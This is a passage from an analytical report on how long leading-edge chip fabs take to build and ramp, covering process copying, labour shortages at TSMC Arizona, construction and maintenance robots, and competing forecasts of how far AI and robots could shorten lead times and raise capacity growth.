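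Most of Intel's competitors knew about Copy Exactly but preferred to change their processes more during the ramp. A marketing director at a toolmaker complained in 2000 that Intel's copying rules left it with some of the oldest equipment in the business. Under the model, the steep growth in demand for AI chips favours freezing the process. But TSMC is still adding N3 capacity four years after that node entered production, and such a long life favours making changes because there is more time to benefit from improvements.

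### Which stages copying shortens

| Stage | What the original supplies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawings, tool list and utility requirements | Permits and local ground conditions |
| Construction | Fewer late changes to the drawings | Concrete, pipework and flushing |
| Tool installation and qualification | Known settings and a tool to match | Delivery, hookup and scanner assembly |
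| Process qualification | A working recipe and earlier reliability results | The wafers' trip through the line and the new site's own tests |
| Yield ramp | Known faults and their fixes | Local faults, cycle time and late tools |

Most of the design savings come before groundbreaking, so they don't reduce lead time measured from that date. Once the tools are ready, a recipe that works the first time might cut process qualification from six months to four. The ramp might take seven months, enough for two consecutive learning cycles, instead of 12. Lead time would then fall from the 48-month baseline to 41 months.

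This is probably near the upper limit. Arizona took about seven months to go from engineering wafers to volume production with a familiar process, which is at least as long as the baseline allows for qualification.

### Different places and newer tools

The water that reaches the tools in a copied fab has to match the original's, including its temperature, but the treatment plant may have to differ. An exact copy of the plant could leave too many impurities in the water if the local supply contains more silica or organic matter. A fab in the Arizona desert also needs different air-handling equipment from one in humid Taiwan to maintain the same cleanroom conditions.

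Altitude can matter too. Intel has a site near Albuquerque, about 1,600 metres above sea level, where air pressure is roughly a sixth lower than on the coast. A furnace running at ambient pressure would grow an oxide film more slowly there. Engineers would have to control the pressure inside the furnace or accept and document a change to the recipe.

New suppliers are harder to deal with because their chemicals may meet every written specification and still contain an impurity that nobody thought to limit. According to TSMC's annual report, most of its chemical suppliers have put their new operations close to its main fabs, so a fab overseas has to import those chemicals or approve new sources. The Arizona yields suggest TSMC managed such differences well, at least for one mature process.

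A tool supplier may also have replaced the original model. Suppose the new model processes 20% more wafers an hour. A fab using the old model would need 12 machines instead of ten. At $50 million each, the two extra machines would cost $100 million. If approving the new model would delay the fab by a month, and the fab could sell 20,000 wafers a month at $10,000 each, the delay would cost $200 million in sales. Copying would be the better choice, unless the supplier can't deliver 12 of the old machines.

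### A company with nothing to copy

A newcomer can buy the same tools as TSMC, but they don't come with the recipes, the list of past faults or a working line for comparison. A process from a research laboratory only partly replaces these. Rapidus started with a 2-nanometre process that IBM had made work on a research line, but it has still had trouble producing working memory cells.

Terafab has the same problem. If TSMC agreed to run the factory, Terafab could copy a process that already works. Without such a partner, its engineers would have to learn much of the process themselves, even if the building went up quickly.

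### What AI could add

AI could help engineers find which differences between two fabs matter. If each fab has 2,000 tools with 500 recorded settings apiece, there are a million pairs of values to compare. Even if only one pair in 1,000 differs, that leaves 1,000 differences, most of them harmless. Software could rank them by their likely effect on the wafers and suggest which to test first.

TSMC already does something like this. According to Tom's Hardware, using AI to help compare and adjust tool data cut the time TSMC needs to validate new tools and bring them into volume production by more than 20%. TSMC hasn't published the original time or described how it measured the reduction. Such software can compare only what someone has recorded, so it would easily find a wrong temperature setting but miss a cooling hose of the wrong length unless someone had measured or photographed it.

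Some of the knowledge a new fab must copy is tacit, meaning that people have never written it down. For example, an experienced technician may recognise a failing pump by its sound. *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* (2019) describes a laboratory experiment on how people pass on such knowledge between production ramp-ups by observation and imitation. TSMC turns some of its staff's experience into standard software procedures and uses wearable devices to let remote teams work together. An AI system could go further by learning from recordings of repairs at the first fab and advising technicians at the second. It would still lack whatever the recordings don't capture, such as how tight a fitting feels.

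AI could also undo the benefits of copying. TSMC uses generative AI to fine-tune process settings, according to SemiWiki. If a separate system tuned each fab, the fabs' processes would gradually diverge, much as Intel's did when engineers made their own improvements. A company could avoid this by testing each proposed change at one site and then applying it everywhere. In Terwiesch and Xu's examples, a factory that learns faster can change its process more because it recovers sooner from each disruption. AI that speeds up learning might therefore shorten the time a new fab must keep its process unchanged.

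## Skilled workers and the robots that might replace them

Even a company with a working fab to copy needs people to build, equip and run the new one. A shortage of tool installers probably delayed TSMC's first Arizona fab by no more than about seven months. Today's robots could have saved little of that time, because they do almost none of the installers' work.

### Builders, installers and operators

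| Workers | Number for one project | Training | Stage a shortage delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction trades | About 10,000 on site each day | Usually a four- to five-year apprenticeship | Construction and hookup |
| Tool installers | Several hundred | A trade or degree, then experience on similar tools | Tool installation and qualification |
| Technicians | 2,000–3,000, including engineers | 8–10 weeks for entry-level work, up to two years for a full qualification | Tool qualification and yield ramp |
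| Engineers | Included above | A degree, then one to two years | Process qualification and yield ramp |

TSMC says nearly 10,000 people a day work on construction at its Arizona site. It expects the first three fabs to employ 6,000 people permanently, an average of 2,000 each, but the first already has 3,000, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Create Up To 12,000 Jobs In US*. The number of installers is a rough estimate based on the 425 person-years Arcadis spent on one project.

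Engineers who are new to chipmaking typically need one to two years of extra training, according to an employer survey cited in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026). TSMC has sent its American engineers to Taiwan for up to 18 months (Gordon, 2023, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*). Tool installers are harder to train in advance, because they learn mostly by working in fabs that are receiving their tools.

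### The Arizona dispute

In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that the Arizona project had too few workers with the expertise to install tools. He postponed production to 2025 and said technicians from Taiwan would come briefly to train local workers. Shilov cites a Nikkei report of a 500-person team. Some specialised in installing tools and getting them to run together, others in the building's mechanical and electrical systems. TSMC said the visitors would not affect the 12,000 people already on site.

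Local unions rejected this account. Aaron Butler, president of the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, wrote that its members had built Intel's fabs for 40 years and had supplied all the hours TSMC requested, according to Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*. He also said TSMC hadn't named any skill the members lacked. The pipefitters' union started a petition against the visas.

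The electricians' union described a shortage but blamed it on low pay and the heat. One of its representatives told Harris (2023) that the union had a request for 120 electricians and nobody to send. Electricians at the site earned $33.65 an hour plus $5 in incentive pay. When they heard on 10 July that the $5 would end, at least 50 left, according to union representatives. TSMC restored the payment a week later and offered a contractor 25 recruits from Taiwan. The electricians' representative suspected that TSMC had caused the shortage deliberately, which seems unlikely because the company was behind schedule. The pipefitters, who were better paid, had less trouble filling jobs.

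Butler's evidence was mostly about building fabs, while Liu was describing tool installation. A spokesperson for the trades council told Manufacturing Dive that Arizona workers had done that type of work for Intel too, under a partnership that trained them on Intel's equipment and processes. Those workers could have been highly skilled and still unfamiliar with TSMC's methods. If so, TSMC could have avoided some of the delay by starting to train them earlier.

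TSMC may have had other motives for announcing a delay. Gordon points to the weak chip market of 2023, and a researcher quoted by Harris thought TSMC was seeking larger subsidies. But a company that wanted to slow down would have had little reason to fly in hundreds of specialists.

After its first tools arrived, the fab needed seven more months than Fab 18 did. Even if a lack of installers caused that entire delay, it would explain less than half of the total difference between the two fabs. Shortages of electricians may also have slowed construction.

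### What changed for the later fabs

In December 2023 TSMC and the trades council agreed that the council would recruit enough skilled workers and that the two would develop training together. TSMC promised to focus on local hiring but kept the right to bring in foreign specialists, according to Manufacturing Dive. A preliminary subsidy deal the following April set aside $50 million for training local workers, according to the White House's *Statement from President Joe Biden on CHIPS and Science Act Preliminary Agreement* (2024).

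TSMC also brought over builders it had worked with for years. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, count five main construction companies in Arizona, three of them Taiwanese.

The national union federation NABTU objected to the visas in *North America's Building Trades Unions Call for Federal Action* (2025) and cited news reports that about half the plant's workers had come from Taiwan. That figure doesn't separate builders from the engineers who run the fab, so it is weak evidence about either group.

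The later fabs can draw on a much more experienced local workforce. About 30,000 construction workers had worked on the site by December 2026, and 4,000 union tradespeople were there that month, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026). This experience makes it more believable that TSMC's second fab will go from first tools to volume production in 10 to 13 months, as the company plans.

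TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reported in May that TSMC still counted labour shortages and visa delays among its main problems. More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end of three-year postings. If many go home, the first fab will lose experienced staff just as the second needs people to get its tools working.

### How large is the shortage?

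The best-known estimates cover the people who run chip factories and design chips, not those who build the factories. *Chipping Away* (2023), a study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics, projected that the US chip industry would grow from 345,000 jobs to 460,000 by 2030. Based on the rate at which students were completing relevant degrees, it estimated that 67,000 of the new jobs might go unfilled, 39% of them technician jobs.

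A 2026 analysis by McKinsey, the SEMI Foundation and a national training network gives a larger figure. The analysis included a survey of employers, according to The Star's *Chip worker shortfall endangers factory revival* (2026). In Business Phoenix's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* reports that the industry would need about 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030, including 104,000 engineers and 73,000 technicians. The projected shortfall is 127,000 to 157,000 workers.

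The Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* notes that this shortfall assumes no change in the supply of newly trained people. It therefore shows how much training or recruitment would have to grow, and isn't a forecast of unfilled jobs. The SEMI Foundation and the network also run training programmes, so they benefit from attention to the problem.

Employment in US chip and electronic component manufacturing fell from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026, according to AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026). AMTEC, a staffing company, argues that the industry is short of particular skills rather than workers in general. Some who left presumably have those skills and might return for a good offer.

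In the short run, fabs compete for construction workers largely with data centres, which will house the AI chips the fabs make. Joycelyn Yue of Skanska, writing for SEMI in 2026, calls skilled labour the biggest constraint on the chip boom and says electricians are in especially high demand because fabs and data centres both need them.

The property company JLL counted about 150,000 people entering the skilled trades through US apprenticeships in a year, against nearly 600,000 advertised jobs, according to Construction Owners' *Skilled trades demand surges as construction industry faces retirement cliff, JLL says*. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because workers who change employers fill many of those jobs. The figures also cover every kind of building, and only some of these workers can work in a cleanroom.

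### Training and higher pay

Some engineers argue that labour does little to limit chip production, since technicians train quickly and higher pay attracts more of them. This argument is convincing when applied to the people who will run the fab. A two-year course that starts at groundbreaking ends in month 24 of the 48-month baseline, six months before the tools are ready. An engineer who leaves at groundbreaking for 18 months in Taiwan returns in month 18. The owner has to pay these people before the fab earns anything, but training them needn't delay the fab.

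Chipmakers could also afford to pay builders more. Raising wages by $10 an hour for all 35 million hours of construction work would cost $350 million. A fab that sells 20,000 wafers a month at $10,000 each would earn that much revenue in less than two months. Some electricians left over $5 an hour, which suggests that workers would respond to a raise of this size.

A raise would attract electricians mostly from other sites, and a data-centre owner can match the offer. An apprentice who starts at groundbreaking may not qualify until after the building is finished. Karsten and Koslosky warn that trained crews may disperse when the current wave of construction ends, leaving the next wave with the same shortage. Yue suggests dividing large electrical contracts into smaller packages in which experienced firms work with newcomers, so that more firms learn to build fabs.

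Spending more helps least with the supply of tool installers, because a higher salary can move an experienced installer from one fab to another but can't quickly produce a new one. Patel and colleagues make a similar point about the limited number of Taiwanese engineers available to start up fabs abroad. AI instruction could shorten training, particularly in diagnosing faults, though trainees would still need time on real machines.

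### Robots on the construction site

Construction robots already do a few narrow jobs. Some print the positions of walls and pipes on the floor from a digital model. Others drill holes in ceilings for anchors, or tie together the steel bars that reinforce concrete. These machines suit fabs because the same jobs recur thousands of times over large, flat areas.

The jobs make up only a small part of the work, though. Under rough assumptions, tying rebar takes about 0.5% of the 35 million hours needed to build a fab, so a robot that tied every bar instantly would barely change the schedule. The fab's 75,000 tonnes of reinforcement would be about 30 million metres of 20-millimetre bar, with 75 million crossings if bars cross every 20 centimetres. Workers who tie half of those crossings at 200 an hour need about 190,000 hours.

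If layout, drilling and tying took 5% of the hours in total, removing them would save less than one of the baseline's 17 months of construction. The saving could be larger where one of these jobs holds up everyone else, as layout often does. Accurate markings also prevent rework.

Pipe welding is a bigger job, but orbital welding machines already make the weld itself. If each joint takes an hour and the arc burns for five minutes, a faster welding robot could save at most those five minutes. A skilled pipefitter would still have to do the other 55 minutes of work, and fab builders struggle to find enough pipefitters.

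### Robots in the cleanroom

Leading-edge fabs need few people to move wafers. Chipmakers have increasingly automated wafer transport since they introduced 300-millimetre fabs (Hirabara, 2026, *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters*). But maintenance still relies heavily on manual work, according to Shim in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*. Technicians open tools, clean the chambers and replace worn parts.

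Lam Research introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro in December 2024. *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* (Price, 2024) describes it as a mobile arm that a human operator controls to clean etch chambers and replace parts. Lam said in its announcement, carried by Semiconductor Digest, that several advanced fabs were already using it. A Samsung vice president told The Robot Report that Dextro's error-free maintenance helps improve yield. Dextro is the most relevant trial for a leading-edge fab, but it does only a few routine jobs on known tools and still needs an operator.

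Other robots patrol fabs and take readings, which leaves technicians more time for repairs, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*.

Humanoid robots have started with easier work. The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics put its first one to work at a packaging and testing plant in Malta, according to IndustryTap's *Humanoid Robots Step Into Chip Factories for the First Time in Europe*. It plans to use more than 100 over the next few years, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. In a demonstration video, one loads a wafer carrier into a tool. Built-in machinery does that job in modern fabs, so the plan may help old factories but would do little for a new leading-edge one.

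The Chinese company Agibot also plans to enter chip packaging and testing. Eight of its robots have loaded and moved parts in a factory, accurate to within 1 millimetre, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). That is accurate enough to place a tray, but fitting a vacuum seal needs finer control and a sense of whether the part has seated properly.

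### What keeps robots out of maintenance

| Obstacle | Would better AI remove it? |
|---|---|
| Joints and cables shed particles | No, robots need seals, covers and suitable materials |
| Many repairs are rare and differ each time | Largely, if robots also have capable hands |
| One mistake can ruin wafers or damage a tool | Partly, because owners will still want proof of reliability |
| Tools and packaging suit human hands | Partly, because some would still need redesigning |

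People shed skin and fibres even in cleanroom suits, so contamination isn't a decisive argument against robots. The design of the tools is a larger problem. Shim reports that more than 97% of parts handling isn't set up for robots, and that the industry takes more than eight years on average to go from recognising the need for standards to using them in fabs. The white paper that Shim describes attributes the problem to equipment design and missing standards rather than to technology.

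SEMI writes such standards, so it has a reason to stress them. Its conclusion also depends on what robots can do. A robot as dexterous as a technician could open today's packaging and use today's handles, which would make some of the redesign unnecessary.

Proving that robots are reliable would take time even if they were excellent. To show with 95% confidence that a robot makes fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 jobs, an owner needs about 3,000 jobs in a row without one. A fab with 2,000 tools that each need a routine service every month could complete that many in six weeks, but for a repair that comes up ten times a year, one fab would need 300 years. Owners could pool results from many fabs, practise on spare equipment or leave the rare repairs to people.

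### Where more hands help

Maintenance robots mainly benefit fabs that are already running. To shorten lead times, robots would have to install tools, which is similar to maintenance but done in less orderly surroundings.

Extra robots would save time only where there was room for them to work at the same time. Suppose hooking up a tool takes 400 work hours and only four people fit around it, so the job takes 100 hours. Four robots working at the same pace would also need to work for 100 hours, and there would be no room for a fifth. But ten crews can hook up ten tools at once, so a fab with hundreds of tools waiting could use many more workers or robots until deliveries or access routes became the limit. Extra robots would help much less with the fab's first EUV scanner, because its modules have to be put together in order and engineers can't align the optics until the machine is assembled.

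## How far advanced AI and robots could cut the total

AI that did only cognitive work might cut the 48-month baseline to about three years, and capable robots might cut it to about two. Reaching one year would also require redesigned tools and processes. Published forecasts differ by more than these figures suggest, partly because some writers estimate how long a fab takes and others estimate how fast total chip capacity can grow.

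### The sceptical argument

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* is the most detailed sceptical case. It is a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by an engineer who develops AI systems at a Samsung fab in the US. SEMI forecasts that capacity at 7 nanometres and below will grow by 14% a year from 2025 to 2028. The engineer expects that AI able to do all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed would raise that rate to only 16.8–18.2%, even with capable humanoid robots.

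The argument rests on five premises:

1. Toolmakers can't expand quickly. ASML's suppliers need time to grind optics and build specialised parts.
2. Engineers can't raise yields without running real wafers, which take months.
3. Physics and chemistry set some waits, which AI can't shorten.
4. Construction is physical work. AI planning would save three to six months of a build that takes 18–38 months.
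5. Humanoid robots would add little, because fabs already move wafers automatically and technicians train quickly.

The engineer does not calculate the final figures from these premises. The engineer multiplies 14% by 1.2 and 1.3 and calls the result "ultimately a guess". The engineer is 70–80% confident in the post's analysis of the bottlenecks, but much less confident about how AI would affect production.

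The forecast also covers only the next two to three years, although the post's question is about the next decade. In the baseline, a fab started on the day such AI arrived would take 36 months to reach volume production, so a three-year forecast leaves out nearly every fab that the AI helped to build from the start. The engineer could be right about those three years even if the forecast doesn't hold for the rest of the decade.

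The post puts ASML's output of EUV scanners at about 65 a quarter in two places and about 65 a year in two others. The yearly figure is right. ASML (2026) gives its 2026 capacity for standard EUV scanners as around 65, and *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026) puts all EUV shipments in 2025 at 48. The quarterly figure may come from sales of all new lithography machines, which ASML (2025) reported as 67 and 66 in two successive quarters. If ASML made 65 EUV scanners a quarter, or 260 a year, the first premise would be much weaker.

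### Objections to the five premises

ASML is already expanding faster than the first premise implies. It plans to raise EUV capacity by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% in 2028, which would take it from 65 scanners a year to about 85 and then 110. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML pass 200 a year within two years, and ASML hopes to reach a little over half that number without such a breakthrough.

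If scanner output kept growing by 30% a year, and each wafer needed the same amount of scanner time, leading-edge capacity would eventually grow by about 30% a year too, well above the 18% the engineer expects with advanced AI. SEMI already forecasts 18% growth in one year, from 982,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 1.16 million in 2026. SEMI has since predicted record spending on fab equipment in 2027, according to I-Connect007's *SEMI Sees Double-Digit Growth in 300mm Fab Spending Through 2027*, so 14% may be too low a starting point.

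The premise is stronger in the short run, because ASML expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Carl Shulman, who researches the economics of advanced AI, argues that this limit could loosen later. He points out in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that many of ASML's suppliers make exotic parts in tiny quantities for a single customer. Those suppliers could switch to mass production if chipmakers wanted 10 or 100 times as many chips from the same node.

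The engineer is right that trials need real wafers, but the conclusion is too strong because AI could save months without eliminating trials. In the six-cycle illustration of a yield ramp, choosing better changes cuts the number of cycles to three, all of which still use real wafers. It is still unclear how many trials AI could save in a real fab.

The fixed waits are fairly short. The post allows a month for concrete to reach full strength, but crews can build on it after about eight days. It also lists the time for particles to settle in the cleanroom, but good filters can remove them in minutes. Concrete, pipe flushing and the longest standard reliability test together take about four and a half of the baseline's 48 months. The slow passage of wafers through the fab is a longer delay, but it can be shortened.

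A reasonable estimate is that better planning could save three to six months of construction. TSMC's Fab 18 beat the baseline by eight months with experienced people doing the planning. The three-to-six-month estimate doesn't account for robots, which could also do the physical work.

The premise about robots mostly concerns a fab that is already running, where it is largely correct. Building a fab takes far more manual work and depends on tool installers, who take longer to train. The engineer adds that owners would want months of testing before trusting a robot near a $300 million scanner. That is a good reason for delay in the cleanroom, but a weaker one on a building site, where a robot carrying pipes could do far less damage.

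### The optimistic argument

Forethought starts from the same long delay and reaches a very different conclusion. It describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Writes better AI software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and tools | Many months, to change the fabs and make the chips | About 65% |
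| Chip production | Builds and runs more fabs, using robots | Years, to build the fabs | About 80% |

The percentages are rough guesses for each loop working alone, once AI and robots do all the work. They exclude human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Forethought puts the chance at about 90% if all three loops run together.

Chip production has the longest delay but the best odds of accelerating, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories if there are enough raw materials, whereas twice as many researchers may not find twice as many ideas. If the robots also improve their own design even slightly, each doubling takes less time than the last.

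Forethought also expects the delay in building fabs to shrink. The feedback loops with short delays would run first, and the better AI they produced could invent faster ways to build fabs. In the fastest of its three scenarios, software progress has already shortened the delay by the time AI starts to expand chip production. In the slowest, software and chip design aren't enough to speed up progress, and chip production starts expanding at roughly its 2020–2024 pace, then accelerates.

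The argument is weakest at the step from robots to fabs. Doubling the number of robots would double the supply of scanners only if the factories that make scanner mirrors and lasers also doubled, along with the factories that equip them. Forethought acknowledges that this chain has a longer delay than the last stage of fab construction, and replies that AI will automate the quick parts first and use the gains to speed up the slow ones. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about inventions nobody has made yet.

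A second paper, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), estimates how fast robots and factories could multiply. Forethought describes it as a rough research note. Until robots are good enough, AI would direct human workers through headsets and phones. Forethought multiplies the gains from better workers (2 times), better-run companies (3 times) and office staff moving to manual jobs (2 times) to get roughly ten times today's physical output.

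Once robots could do all the work, their number might double in about a year. One of the two calculations behind this figure starts from US manufacturing, which uses about $2 of physical capital for every $1 of value it adds in a year. At that rate, it would need about two years to produce as much capital as it contains. Forethought then shortens this to a year or less, mainly because AI would run the factories better and around the clock.

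The same calculation gives a much longer time for a fab. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, a $20 billion fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month brings in $2.4 billion a year. Even with no expenses, it would take more than eight years to earn back its cost. A fab requires far more capital relative to its output than the average factory, so a one-year doubling time for robots doesn't directly apply to chip production.

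### Other published estimates

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is closer to the sceptics. The research institute, which studies trends in AI, puts the lead time for a new leading-edge fab at four to five years, including permits and other preparation. A major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years. The institute estimates that each tenfold increase in an AI company's computing power adds about a year to lead times, because the company moves from renting chips to buying them, then to building data centres and finally to paying for fabs. It projects that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

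Epoch AI accepts that robots and AI-optimised designs could shorten these lead times, but doesn't expect them to prevent a slowdown. It doesn't estimate how much time they would save at a fab.

Shulman is more optimistic, mainly because of how quickly the machines could pay for themselves. A processor that costs $30,000 and does work worth $100 an hour earns back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. A $50,000 robot doing the work of several factory workers would take months. Shulman warns that this payback time differs from the time the machines would need to build copies of themselves, because a company that wants to double everything in a year has to build whole factories and can't spread their cost over a decade.

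The first robots would have to come from existing factories. Shulman suggests converting the car industry, which makes more than 60 million vehicles a year and, judging by weight, could instead make about a billion human-sized robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines the parts and factories this would require and gives much lower figures. It estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could plausibly reach 5–10 million a year by the end of 2030, limited at first by the supply of precision gears. This assumes that ordinary human managers run the expansion, so production might grow faster with very capable AI.

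A large fab site needs about 10,000 workers at a time, so even a few million robots would be plenty for fabs. Whether the robots can do the work is a more serious question than their number.

Denain and Rivière also looked for past cases in which a sudden need sped up production. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber output went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, though building that industry from nearly nothing still took four years. These cases show output growing very fast without any great change in how long a factory takes to build. They aren't examples of automation removing the need for trial and error, which the Samsung engineer had asked for.

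| Source | What it estimates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* | Growth of leading-edge capacity with AI and robots | 16.8–18.2% a year, up from 14% |
| Epoch AI | Lead time for a new leading-edge fab, including preparation | 4–5 years |
| Forethought | Chance that automated chip production accelerates by itself | About 80% |
| Forethought | First doubling time for robots that build robots | About 1 year |
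| Denain and Rivière | Time to build a robot factory | 6–9 months in China, 2 years or more in the West |

None of these sources works through a fab stage by stage on the assumption that AI labour is abundant. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that hardly anyone does this kind of engineering analysis for any industry. The only public example it identifies is Damon Binder's study of a stripped-down solar power system, which found that robots could double the system in a matter of weeks. A solar panel is far simpler than a fab, so that result doesn't establish how far AI and robots could cut a fab's lead time.

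### Three scenarios

Applying the baseline formula to each stage gives a rough version of the missing analysis. All figures are in months.

| Stage | Baseline | AI for thinking only | AI with capable robots | Redesigned tools and processes as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 20 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Tool installation and qualification | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Process qualification | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
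| Ramp to full output | 12 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| **Total** | **48** | **36.5** | **25.5** | **11** |
| Speed-up | – | 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 4.4 times |

**AI for thinking only.** People still do all the manual work. Construction takes 20 ÷ 1.25 = 16 months, a saving within the Samsung engineer's range. Tool installation and qualification take 10 ÷ 1.25 = 8 months, in line with McKinsey's estimate for better planning and TSMC's reported saving in validating tools. Process qualification falls to 4.5 months if AI finds enough weaknesses beforehand that the owner can start production during the last reliability test. The ramp takes 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 months, as if engineers needed four learning cycles instead of six.

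The ramp is the most uncertain input. The total would be 34.5 months if AI halved the number of cycles, and 40.5 months if its advice were no better than the engineers' own.

This fab would reach volume production in month 28.5, almost exactly when Fab 18 did. AI of this kind might therefore make an average project about as fast as TSMC's best.

**AI with capable robots.** In this scenario, robots work as well as skilled people, but the building, tools and process stay the same. Of the 20 months of construction, about three are spent waiting and 17 working. People on a single weekday shift work 50 hours a week. The same number of robots working all 168 hours would finish the work in 17 × 50 ÷ 168 ≈ 5 months. The three months of waiting would remain, so construction would take about 8 months.

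Eight months is fast for a fab, though Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took the same time from groundbreaking to its first trial cars, as Denain and Rivière note. The result may be too optimistic. Crews already worked around the clock in Kumamoto, and the building still took 18 months. If robots only matched Fab 18's 12 months, the total would be 29.5 months. Robots that worked twice as fast as people would cut the total only to 23 months, because waits would then make up more than half of construction time.

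Cutting an ordinary tool installation from eight weeks to two is a fourfold speed-up, which would shorten the tool stage from 10 months to 2.5. But the EUV scanner sets a minimum of about five months, so the stage takes that long. Robots don't shorten the last two stages in this scenario, because machines already carry the wafers.

With construction this short, tools that took 18 months to arrive would push the total back up to 35.5 months unless the owner ordered them before groundbreaking.

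**Redesigned tools and processes as well.** This scenario is the most speculative because it depends on machines that don't exist. Rapid-hardening concrete and better pipe cleaning cut construction waits from 3 months to about 1.5. Making half of the building as modules in workshops cuts on-site work from 5 months to 2.5. Tool installation takes 2 months, which would require a scanner that arrives nearly complete and aligns itself.

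Wafers take 15 days to pass through the fab, which Rapidus has promised for its most urgent lots but not yet demonstrated. At that speed, process qualification takes about two months, with 15 days for the wafers and six weeks for the reliability test. Starting production during the test no longer saves much, because the first chips would be ready long before the test result.

A learning cycle takes 17 days, including two for analysis, instead of 110 days. That is 6.5 times as fast, so the ramp could in principle take 12 ÷ (1.5 × 6.5) = 1.2 months. The table lists three months because the fab still has to install the rest of its tools.

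If wafers took 50 days, Rapidus's target for ordinary lots, the total would rise only from 11 months to about 13. If wafers moved no faster than today, the total would be 18.5 months, and if the scanner also still needed five months, it would be 21.5.

The 11 months also exclude the time needed to invent and test the new machines. The philosopher Toby Ord counts designing a successor to EUV lithography among the feedback loops that take decades (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). AI might shorten that a great deal, but the first such fab would still come years after work on it began. Changing so many steps at once would also be risky.

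### Why shorter lead times raise growth less than expected

A long lead time delays new capacity but doesn't limit how much can be added. Ten fabs started together reach full output in month 48, just as one would.

The delay does slow growth when existing capacity has to pay for new capacity. Suppose each unit of capacity funds new units at a rate of *a* per year, and they start working after a delay of *L* years. The capacity added today then depends on how much existed *L* years ago. If capacity grows steadily at a rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL) at that time, so

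**g = a × exp(−gL)**

With *a* = 1, each fab's worth of capacity pays for one more every year. With no delay, *g* would be 1. A four-year delay reduces *g* to 0.30, which compounds to 35% growth a year. Cutting the delay to one year raises *g* to 0.57, or 76% a year, roughly doubling annual growth.

Today's pace, growth of 14% a year with a four-year delay, corresponds to a much lower *a* of about 0.22. The next table shows the three scenarios under both values.

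| Lead time | Yearly growth if a = 0.22 | Yearly growth if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 14% | 35% |
| 36.5 months | 15% | 42% |
| 25.5 months | 17% | 51% |
| 11 months | 20% | 79% |

If *a* stays at 0.22, AI with capable robots raises growth from 14% to 17%, which is within the Samsung engineer's range. Even building fabs instantly would raise it only to 25%. The engineer's guess is therefore about what we would expect if AI speeds up each fab but the industry keeps investing at the same rate. Forethought's acceleration requires *a* to rise as well, and the two sides disagree more about that than about lead time.

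Revenue from AI processors might allow a large rise in *a*. The $20 billion fab that earns $2.4 billion a year from wafers couldn't reach an *a* above 0.12, even if the owner reinvested every dollar. But an AI processor sells for far more than the silicon in it. If each wafer yields 30 good processors that sell for $30,000 each, the fab's output is worth $216 billion a year. That total also covers memory, packaging and design, but the AI industry could pay for another fab every year with only 9% of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same loop in general terms, in which better AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more computing power.

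The money helps only if someone can supply the scanners, electricity and permits. Robots might therefore add more to the industry's growth by working in the factories of ASML and its suppliers than by working on the fab's building site. In those factories they would shorten lead time less, but they would let the industry start more fabs at once.

A higher *a* and a shorter delay also increase each other's effect on growth. Raising *a* from 1 to 2 increases annual growth from 35% to 49% if fabs take four years, but from 79% to 143% if they take 11 months.

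If *a* and the delay *L* stay constant, growth is exponential, however large *a* is. For growth to keep accelerating, as Forethought expects, *a* has to keep rising or *L* has to keep falling. Ord shows that a feedback loop with a minimum delay can still speed up for a long time, but can't approach infinity at a fixed date, as some simpler models of AI progress do. If each trip around the loop adds the same percentage, growth becomes exponential once the delay reaches its minimum.

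These growth rates also apply only in the long run. In the first years after a surge in investment, the delay matters more. If owners started many new fabs at the end of 2027 and built them by ordinary methods, they would reach full output at the end of 2031. If they instead waited until the end of 2030, when Denain and Rivière think millions of humanoid robots a year might be available, they would reach full output in early 2033, over a year later, even if the robots arrived on time and each fab took only 25.5 months to build.
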